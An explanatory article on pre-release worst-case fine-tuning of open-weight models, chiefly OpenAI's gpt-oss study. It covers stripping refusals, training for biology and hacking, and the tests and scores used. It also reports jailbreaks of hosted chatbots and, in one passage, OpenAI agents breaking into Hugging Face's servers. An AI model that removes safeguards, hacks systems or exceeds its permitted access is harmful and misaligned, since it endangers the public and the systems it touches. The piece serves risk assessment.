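# Worst-case fine-tuning estimates before the release of open-weight AI models

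## What can someone do to a model once its weights are public?

A worst-case fine-tuning estimate is a developer's test, before releasing a model's weights, of how dangerous someone could make the model afterwards, when the developer can no longer do much about it. The developer trains a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then tests it. The best-known example concerns gpt-oss, a pair of language models that OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the larger model was trained for biological and cyber misuse and how it then performed. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

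A language model reads text and produces more text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output is useful. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on new data or with new rewards, and it usually costs a small fraction of the original training. In reinforcement learning, one method of fine-tuning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

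Refusals come from the same process. Developers train a model to decline requests for things like malware or help with explosives. This training adds a pattern to the weights, alongside those for grammar and chemistry. Nothing protects that pattern from further training, so anyone who has the weights can train it away.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Most people use language models through a hosted service. ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that OpenAI and Anthropic control, and users send questions and receive answers without access to the weights. The owner of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, change it overnight, block a customer, or withdraw the model entirely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development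 of biological weapons. Anthropic says it banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes monitoring its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

These controls have serious gaps. Users get round the refusals of hosted models with clever prompts (jailbreaking), and people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. But an owner who discovers such misuse can still respond.

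Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do very little about how they are used. The model runs on the user's own machine, offline if they like, and the developer sees none of the questions. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people with bad intentions will not install it. It can also forbid misuse in its terms, as Google did with Gemma, an early family of its open-weight models. Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Gemma* that despite those terms "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". They also called the release irreversible, which is the main reason to test beforehand.

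The same freedom has legitimate uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate the break-in. CBS News reported that the safeguards on hosted models had misclassified the investigators' work as an attack and blocked it.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two things an adversary might do with the weights. The first is anti-refusal training, which is fine-tuning that makes a model stop declining harmful requests. It adds no knowledge, so a model that could not have found the mistake in a laboratory protocol before the training will try afterwards but still fail. The second is training the model on data and practice tasks from biology or computer intrusion to make it more capable in a dangerous field than it was at release. This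 takes more money and expertise. It can also happen without malicious intent, because researchers and defenders use the same skills, and someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or security work may raise its dangerous abilities as a by-product.

Wallace and colleagues criticize developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating possible harm by how often a model refused unsafe prompts. They cite the Gemma report and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta tuned Llama 3 for two measures, the share of responses that break a safety policy (the violation rate) and the share of harmless prompts that the model declines (the false refusal rate). Google ran public benchmarks for toxicity and bias, and compared Gemma with a rival model on about 400 prompts that tested basic safety. The larger Gemma had a win rate of 63.5%, counting each tie as half a win.

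Refusal rates describe the model as the developer released it, but a determined adversary will modify it first. Suppose one model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests and contains a great deal of virology knowledge, while another refuses 60 and contains almost none. After some anti-refusal training, both refuse almost nothing, and the first is far more dangerous even though its original refusal rate made it look safer. Refusal rates also don't measure what a model could learn from further training in a dangerous field. They do show how the model will behave for ordinary users who don't modify it, and Wallace and colleagues grant that they provide a useful signal.

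Some of the protection that developers measure comes from outside the model's weights. Meta reported lower violation rates when it ran its models with Llama Guard, a separate safety system that it also publishes. Someone who runs Llama 3 on their own hardware can leave Llama Guard out.

The complaint is a little unfair to Meta, which also tested whether Llama 3 helped people do harm. In one study, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half experts in offensive security and half novices, attempted one simulated hacking challenge with only the internet and then another with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. The model gave neither group a significant advantage. In another study, teams of two spent six hours writing fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search, a collection of scientific papers and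 the ability to run code. Specialists graded the plans and again found no significant difference.

The two studies were expensive measurements of ability, but in its account of them Meta doesn't mention testing a version of Llama 3 that had first been trained to comply with requests or to be better at biology. If Llama 3 refused to answer some of the participants' questions, the results understate how much an altered copy would have helped them.

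### Altered models in circulation

Removing a model's refusals used to take expertise, but it no longer does. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story published in The Irish Times in May 2026, describes how the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The tool's author told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. These totals are his own count, and he has an interest in reporting large ones. He had also removed the safeguards from a newer Google model, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the removal of safeguards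 "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

Other counts are consistent with this. NPR's figures, reported by WXXI News, put the number of Hugging Face models altered by one common method at about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. By the autumn, CBS News had found more than 8,000 under that method's name. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of altered models in crime, looked for models altered by any method and identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 on the site. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. The ten most popular account for at least 25 million of those downloads, so the average is a poor guide to the typical model. Download counts also don't show how many people use the models.

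The most informative count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), because it separates originals from copies. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged versions, about 2.4 for every original, in compressed formats that suit ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month before the release of the tool that the Financial Times tried, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. That is about 1,500 originals, made by all methods, between the tool's release and early March. The toolmaker's figure of 3,500 by May from his tool alone is hard to reconcile with this total, unless output rose steeply again or he was counting copies. The 10a Labs figures have weaknesses too. A single AI classifier sorted the repositories, nobody checked its work by hand, and the same weights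 can appear in more than one repository.

For a developer considering release, the exact totals matter less than how easily altered models can be copied. Once one person with the necessary skill has altered a model and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it and needs only the skill to run it. Copies remain even if the original upload is taken down. An account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but downstream copies of those models persist. The average downloader's skill is therefore almost irrelevant compared with that of the most capable person who might alter the model and share it.

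Many of the altered models in circulation are fairly weak. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, while the larger gpt-oss model has around 120 billion. The alterations also often leave some refusals in place. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 altered models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

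These counts cover only models whose refusals are missing, so they don't show how many people have trained a model for skill in a dangerous field. Among the applications built on altered models, 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. It describes these as conventional programs whose harmful purpose came from prompts and connected software, with no further change to the model. A developer can therefore assume that somebody will remove the refusals from any popular open-weight model. The public record is much less clear about how much dangerous ability somebody could add, and a developer that wants to know before release has to try adding it.

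### Capability thresholds

An estimate of what an altered model can do is of little use unless some level of capability would change the decision to release it. Developers call such levels capability thresholds. The thresholds for gpt-oss come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm.

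In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The level above High is Critical, which covers unprecedented dangers. OpenAI requires safeguards on a High model before deploying it. It can build these around a model it hosts but mostly not around downloaded weights, so a High rating nearly rules out releasing a model as open-weight.

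When Wallace and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's best models were well below High in cybersecurity, though the company already treated one of them, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and could not rule out Critical for its next model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that month that the company was rewriting the framework that defines these levels, so the definitions may change. NPR cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones. If this is right, open-weight models could reach High before long.

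Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Absolute risk is a model's risk measured against a fixed limit, regardless of what else is available. Mesnard and colleagues made a marginal-risk argument in 2024, when they judged that Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk because people already had access to larger systems. OpenAI's High level in biology measures absolute risk, since its baseline stays in 2021 however good the freely available models become. A new model can therefore exceed the High level while adding almost nothing to what people can already download.

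## How did OpenAI build a worst-case version of gpt-oss?

OpenAI calls its worst-case procedure for gpt-oss malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Researchers applied it to a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Eric Wallace, one of the two lead authors, said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do.

Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in outline, to avoid giving adversaries instructions, and OpenAI has not released the modified weights. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the training exactly, but the outline is detailed enough for them to judge most of the choices behind it.

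### The assumed attacker

The worst case depends on the attacker's skills and resources. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect data on harmful subjects. This attacker can spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone with a laptop and no training is less capable and can only download a model that another person has altered. A government with its own AI laboratory is more capable and may not need OpenAI's weights.

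The last assumption matters because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from the release. But the adversary's assumed budget does little to justify it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within the budget. The adversary would then be held back mainly by a lack of expertise and data, and by the cost of the failed experiments that usually come before a successful run.

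The exercise doesn't cover better-funded actors. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights (METR, 2025). OpenAI didn't ask METR to assess such cases.

To imitate its chosen adversary, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Few outsiders are likely to have anything as good. If OpenAI's specialists can't bring gpt-oss to High capability with the company's best methods, an attacker with worse methods and a similar budget probably can't either. But good training methods don't make up for missing data, so an attacker with better data on a dangerous subject might still do better than OpenAI did.

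Wallace and colleagues were looking for gains in particular dangerous subjects. They didn't expect the extra training to transform the model, since OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through a great deal of reinforcement learning. They trained and tested the model at its highest reasoning setting, which lets it reason at the greatest length.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks a third category of danger, the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Wallace and colleagues built no special version of gpt-oss for this category. They judged the model well short of that threshold, and they thought further fine-tuning would bring out little more ability because its ordinary training had already covered many software engineering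 and research tasks. OpenAI instead ran its usual self-improvement tests on the released model and on a version without refusals.

### Less biology in the original training

Before anyone fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI had already tried to limit how much it learned about dangerous biology. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text. OpenAI removed harmful material from that collection, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had already used for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

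OpenAI had halved the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and an attacker might try to put it back. Wallace and colleagues checked indirectly how much this would achieve by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and ran both models on biology tests. The two performed about equally, which suggests that the missing data didn't matter much.

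So halving the data seems to have done little to protect the model, and restoring the missing half might not help an attacker much. The comparison is rough, because the two models may differ in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. It is also better evidence about the datasets that OpenAI halved than about the documents that its filters removed completely. Wallace and colleagues accept that more pre-training on those documents might raise the model's dangerous abilities further than their own fine-tuning did.

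### Removing the refusals

OpenAI built three modified versions of gpt-oss. The simplest is the anti-refusal version, sometimes called "helpful-only". OpenAI gave it an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%.

Earlier researchers had removed the refusals of open-weight models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI preferred reinforcement learning, which it had also used to make helpful-only versions of its hosted models, including ChatGPT Agent. With mild adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the training had damaged the model, low scores afterwards would be poor evidence of what a more careful attacker could achieve.

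Wallace and colleagues used the anti-refusal version as a reference point throughout their experiments. When the biology version scores higher than the released model, comparing both with the anti-refusal version shows how much of the gain came from removing refusals alone.

### Training for biology

OpenAI trained the biology version using reinforcement learning with a web browser. gpt-oss could already browse, but the researchers trained it to browse better because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, searching the web and reading what it found.

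Some of the training material was public, including question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory methods. OpenAI added internal datasets, including multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry and exercises on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn from experience and seldom write down. It had made these exercises with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. OpenAI also used the anti-refusal data and the browsing tasks that it had used to train Deep Research, its tool for long online investigations.

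In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. To address this, OpenAI created another dataset by having o3, one of its hosted models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to identify the errors. OpenAI added this dataset after METR recommended training data closer to one of the main tests.

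Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of these datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, so this probably makes the estimate too high. The overestimate is smaller in practice because a novice can download a model that someone more skilled has trained.

Parts of the training data closely resemble the tests. For example, OpenAI trained the model to find errors in protocols and then tested it on the same kind of task. Such training can raise a score by more than it raises the underlying ability, which would be a flaw in ordinary research but is reasonable in a worst-case estimate. A high score might partly reflect familiarity with the format, but a low score after so much relevant training is fairly strong evidence that the model's ability is limited.

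### Training for hacking

A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking exercise in which the organizers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, behind, for example, a flawed program, a vulnerable website or weak encryption. A contestant who finds and exploits the flaw can retrieve the flag, which proves that the attack worked. The format suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer without a human judge.

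OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 of these challenges, which came from public competitions. Some were rated high-school or university level, and others had no difficulty rating. They covered cryptography, forensics, websites, and the analysis and exploitation of programs. The model typed commands into a terminal in a contained environment with standard security-testing tools. OpenAI reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. It used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. This is a common precaution, because a model can get better at its practice problems without getting better at new ones.

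The model could also browse the web, where people publish solutions to old competitions. To keep it from finding them, the researchers had o3 search several times for sites that held a solution or the source code of a challenge, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked pages containing the flag or the name of the challenge, except where the name was a generic security term. They saw no cheating. However, blocking entire sites may also have removed explanations that a real attacker would find useful.

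Wallace and colleagues also tried other forms of elicitation, meaning ways to bring out a model's full ability in a test. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and they had the model propose several next steps and choose among them. For some of the biology tests, they ran several copies of the model on the same question and took the most common answer. None of this added much, so the three builds rely mainly on reinforcement learning.

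### The biology tests

OpenAI couldn't safely let novices try to make a weapon with the model's help, so it mainly used proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests whose scores are used to estimate a dangerous ability. Most of the questions concern ordinary laboratory work and test steps where a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck, such as working out why an experiment failed. The table lists the four tests that OpenAI ran itself, followed by four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

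| Test | What the model has to do | What it stands in for | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Correct errors in published protocols (108 questions) | Rescuing a known procedure that has failed | 54%; median expert 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct errors in 52 unpublished protocols | Practical skill that isn't available online | 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions | Know-how that outsiders lack | 80% by consensus; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
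| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | Planning and preparing an attack | About 20% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Answer 101 multiple-choice questions | Solving problems in virology experiments | 22% on the original test, with images |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose all the correct answers | Knowledge needed to work with selected pathogens | None reported |
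| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all the correct answers (200 questions) | Command of basic laboratory methods | None reported |
| World-Class Biology | Write answers to 70 open questions | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | None reported |

ProtocolQA was probably the most important of these for the release decision. METR explains that o3, which was already close to OpenAI's High level, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a modified gpt-oss had beaten the experts on ProtocolQA as well, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the model was below High.

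OpenAI took the questions from a multiple-choice set by FutureHouse, a research organization, and converted them to short-answer format to make them harder and more realistic. Each question describes a protocol containing a serious error and the disappointing laboratory result, and asks for a correction. OpenAI's GPT-4o model graded the answers. The baseline comes from 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, but OpenAI describes it inconsistently. Wallace and colleagues call 54% the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the consensus score.

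Because the ProtocolQA protocols are public, a model may have seen the correct versions during training. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. It asked scientists to write down procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that could not be found online. Scientists who adapted a procedure from a publication had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each describing a plausible mistake and the failed experiment that followed. OpenAI kept 52 protocols from more than 100 submissions.

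Twelve other experts with doctorates answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline, and the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, or 36.4%. With so few experts, two or three people's scores largely determine the threshold.

The tacit-knowledge test has two expert baselines. For the consensus baseline, OpenAI used the most common expert answer to each question, which was correct 80% of the time. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. A model that scored 70% would therefore outscore most individual experts but score below the consensus.

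Gryphon Free Response is the most direct test of harmful knowledge. Its questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and an AI grader marks the answers against detailed criteria. It is the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the released model refused a substantial share of questions, so without anti-refusal training, the model's score would have revealed almost nothing about its knowledge.

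SecureBio's tests cover more subjects, but their comparison with humans is weaker. gpt-oss can't process images, so OpenAI left out the virology questions that need them. Human experts averaged 22% on the original test, which isn't a proper baseline for the remaining 101 questions. SecureBio also examined the model by hand and with some longer tasks, including biological design.

SecureBio's later work supports testing a version without refusals, even when the questions look harmless. In an assessment of a newer model, SecureBio found that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular biology tests. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the launch candidate and a version with refusals removed, and uses three of the four tests from the gpt-oss work.

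These tests measure what the model can answer, and none of them involves a novice using it in a laboratory. The High threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help, so deciding from these results whether the model meets it requires judgement. Wallace and colleagues leave the final risk rating to OpenAI's wider review.

### The cybersecurity tests

The professional-level capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find and exploit individual weaknesses. Each takes at least two linked steps to solve, and OpenAI excluded any that a contestant could solve by copying a textbook example. OpenAI didn't train the cyber version on any of the professional-level challenges. It couldn't use the high-school and university challenges to test this version because they were in the training data.

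OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and used the results to calculate pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. This can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%, chance of succeeding at least once in 12. Repeated attempts make sense for an attacker who is privately searching a copy of some software for flaws, but they are riskier against a live system, where failures may attract attention.

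The second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. OpenAI used five. The hardest is an online shop spread over several machines, where the model must exploit a series of weaknesses and move between the machines. The other four involve gaining greater access to a small network, making contact with an isolated machine, misusing exposed cloud credentials, and tampering with shared content.

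OpenAI tested the model on each range with different amounts of help. In the normal condition, the model received only the goal and a login key. In the others, it also received either a rough plan or part of the code for a solution. Of all the tests, the ranges come closest to the automated operations in OpenAI's definition of High, although they are simpler than a real company's network.

Neither kind of test has a measured human baseline, but Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. They treat failure as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need for independent attacks, but they don't treat success as proof of High capability. If a model had done very well, OpenAI would have needed harder tests.

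### The comparison models

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with several open-weight models and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High too. The newer ChatGPT Agent couldn't be used for this comparison in biology because OpenAI was already treating it as High there.

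For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an adversary might get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. For the cybersecurity tests, they used the ordinary version because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Wallace and colleagues included them to help estimate marginal risk, which they gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company couldn't withdraw gpt-oss once it was released. They made this comparison only in biology. In cybersecurity they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so those results can't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than existing open-weight models.

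OpenAI didn't fine-tune the three rival models for harm or give them the same browsing tools. When they refused to answer, it used jailbreak prompts and repeated attempts. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing might add. Of the three, SecureBio's four tests included only DeepSeek R1-0528, with and without browsing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after that analysis was complete.

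Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this unequal treatment mostly favoured gpt-oss. If a rival still matched or beat it, they could be fairly confident that people already had access to a model at least as capable. But some of the modified gpt-oss's lead over other rivals may have come from the extra training, so the comparison could overstate how dangerous the release was relative to them.

They also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the three rivals as their developers had published them. This is a fairer comparison of the released models, but it can't show which would gain most from malicious fine-tuning. Testing whether gpt-oss is unusually easy to improve would require giving every model the same training, which Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to do.

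## How did the modified models score, and how did that lead to release?

After its extra training, gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 in biology and slightly worse in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. It concluded that even a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss would be below High, and released gpt-oss.

The scores come from two documents that cover slightly different checkpoints, or saved copies, of the model. OpenAI's model card covers the release version, while Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished checkpoint. They describe the two as similar in ability but warn that the scores aren't exactly comparable. This matters mainly where one model leads another by only a point or two.

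### Biology

The table shows how the biology version compared with human experts, with o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

| Test | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the individual baseline (63%), below the consensus (80%) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
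| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Gryphon Free Response | Above the baseline (about 20%) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | No common baseline | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means very little, because some of the confidence intervals are several points wide and, in the model card, o3 has the highest score on this test.

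Compared with experts, the modified model did well on questions it could answer by recalling or looking up information, as on Gryphon Free Response and the tacit-knowledge test. It did much worse at finding faults in protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. None of the models in the model card, including o3, matched the median expert on ProtocolQA or reached the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on seeing what is happening.

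On the knowledge tests alone, the modified model would have appeared to match or outperform experts. OpenAI's case that it was below High in biology therefore depends on its weakness at troubleshooting protocols and on the comparison with o3.

Matching o3 is a considerable achievement, at least in virology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an article introducing the Virology Capabilities Test, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test's original version, which includes images. Expert virologists averaged about half that, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities. In direct comparisons, o3 outperformed 94% of them. The best hosted models have since improved, and SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% in 2026.

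The modified gpt-oss model ranked a little lower in SecureBio's wider examination than in the four tests. According to OpenAI's summary, it was generally better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

### Where the biology gains came from

The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, but this increase is poor evidence that the biology training added much to the model's knowledge. The versions of gpt-oss without refusals could also put together information on all five stages of creating a biological threat, so the released model probably had much of this knowledge already.

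The released model seldom refused questions on OpenAI's other three tests, so fewer refusals can't explain much of the improvement there. Browsing probably mattered more. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, which leaves a fairly small contribution from the specialist biology data.

This is partly reassuring. If the expensive, specialized part of the training added little, spending somewhat more on the same methods probably wouldn't have made the model much more capable.

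It also means that a weaker adversary than the one OpenAI assumed could have achieved much of the worst case. Removing refusals takes few resources, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. The adversary would still lack whatever the model gained from OpenAI's additional browsing training, which would be harder to copy.

### Cybersecurity

The cyber version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but its score was within the original's confidence interval, so the gain may be due to chance. In the model card, its score is three percentage points below o3's. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the cyber tests.

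Wallace and colleagues label these as 95% intervals but describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resampled scores, which would cover only 90%. True 95% intervals would generally be wider and make the gain look even less certain.

Without help, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges. Published accounts differ on how the models did with help. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they received hints, which implies that some then succeeded. OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The two accounts might cover different checkpoints or use "hints" to mean different kinds of help.

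OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. Thirty failures make it very unlikely that the model could carry out such operations reliably, but they don't prove that it has no chance of success. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent trial would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time.

The ranges are good evidence about whether a model can automate whole operations, but weaker evidence about whether it can find and exploit important vulnerabilities. Either ability would make a model High. To test the second, OpenAI relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, where the modified model nearly matched o3. The modified model's training data also contained no examples of real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers.

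### Why the cyber training helped so little

One explanation Wallace and colleagues offer is that the two things that helped most in biology were of almost no use in the cyber tests. Removing refusals, for example, couldn't help because the original gpt-oss never refused a task in those tests.

Browsing didn't help the cyber version much either, although OpenAI had trained it to solve these challenges with a browser available. Wallace and colleagues used an AI classifier to review the model's attempts and found that it didn't try to browse in 74% of them. Browsing turned up information that helped the model make progress only 4% of the time.

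Most of the failures they saw were weaknesses in carrying out any long task on a computer and had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools could run before timing out, wasted time on slow commands, and sometimes gave up and guessed. It also made mistakes with its tools, neglected the hints it received in the cyber ranges, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long computer tasks, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises made little difference.

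The explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to extend to later models. If poor persistence and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss, a model that handles long tasks better could be much more dangerous without knowing anything new about hacking. Better software around the model might also make up for some of these weaknesses, so the estimate could be below the true worst case.

The other elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried in cybersecurity added at most four percentage points. When they trained gpt-oss on another model's solutions, they also tried having it rephrase them first, in case it learned badly from text unlike its own, but this didn't help.

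Wallace and colleagues say none of these methods would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level, but a four-point gain is larger than the three-point gap between the cyber version and o3 in the model card. The figures come from different checkpoints, and gains from separate methods can't necessarily be added together. Still, gpt-oss may have been roughly as good as o3 on these challenges. The failures on the cyber ranges are stronger evidence that it was below High.

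### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also let the model try again. Pass@k extends pass@12 to any number of attempts, k. If a model has a chance p of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose p is 1%. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. It takes 138 attempts to reach 75%. A very unreliable model can therefore be useful to someone who can make many attempts and tell which one worked.

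It is usually easy to tell whether a hacking attempt has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't, but it is harder to tell whether an answer to a biology question is correct without doing the experiment.

Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent. If one attempt is based on a wrong reading of the challenge, later ones are likely to be too, so the hundredth attempt adds less than the second. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues replace k in the formula with k<sup>α</sup>, where α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the chance of success in the example above falls from 63% to about 10%.

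They fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results on the professional-level challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts in private, but probably not against a live system.

The figure of 367 attempts is only a rough estimate. The paper calls it naive and doesn't report the fitted values of p and α. If the curve was fitted to OpenAI's usual 16 attempts per challenge, 367 is more than 20 times as many attempts as the data covers. The formula also assumes that every challenge can be solved with enough attempts. If the model can't solve some of them at all, the number needed to reach 75% could be much higher or might not exist.

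A caption in the same paper instead defines "professional human level" as 50% and gives the number of attempts needed to reach it as hundreds. This doesn't fit well with the estimate for 75%, because under the formula, solving half the challenges would take at most about 184 attempts, and fewer if the attempts resemble one another. The safest reading is that gpt-oss would need between many dozens and several hundred attempts to perform like a professional on these exercises. Needing that many attempts would be a real obstacle for some attackers, though others could easily afford the computing.

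### The case for release

OpenAI justifies releasing gpt-oss by claiming that the model stays below High in biology and cybersecurity even after a skilled adversary has fine-tuned it, and that releasing it barely advances what open-weight models can do in biology.

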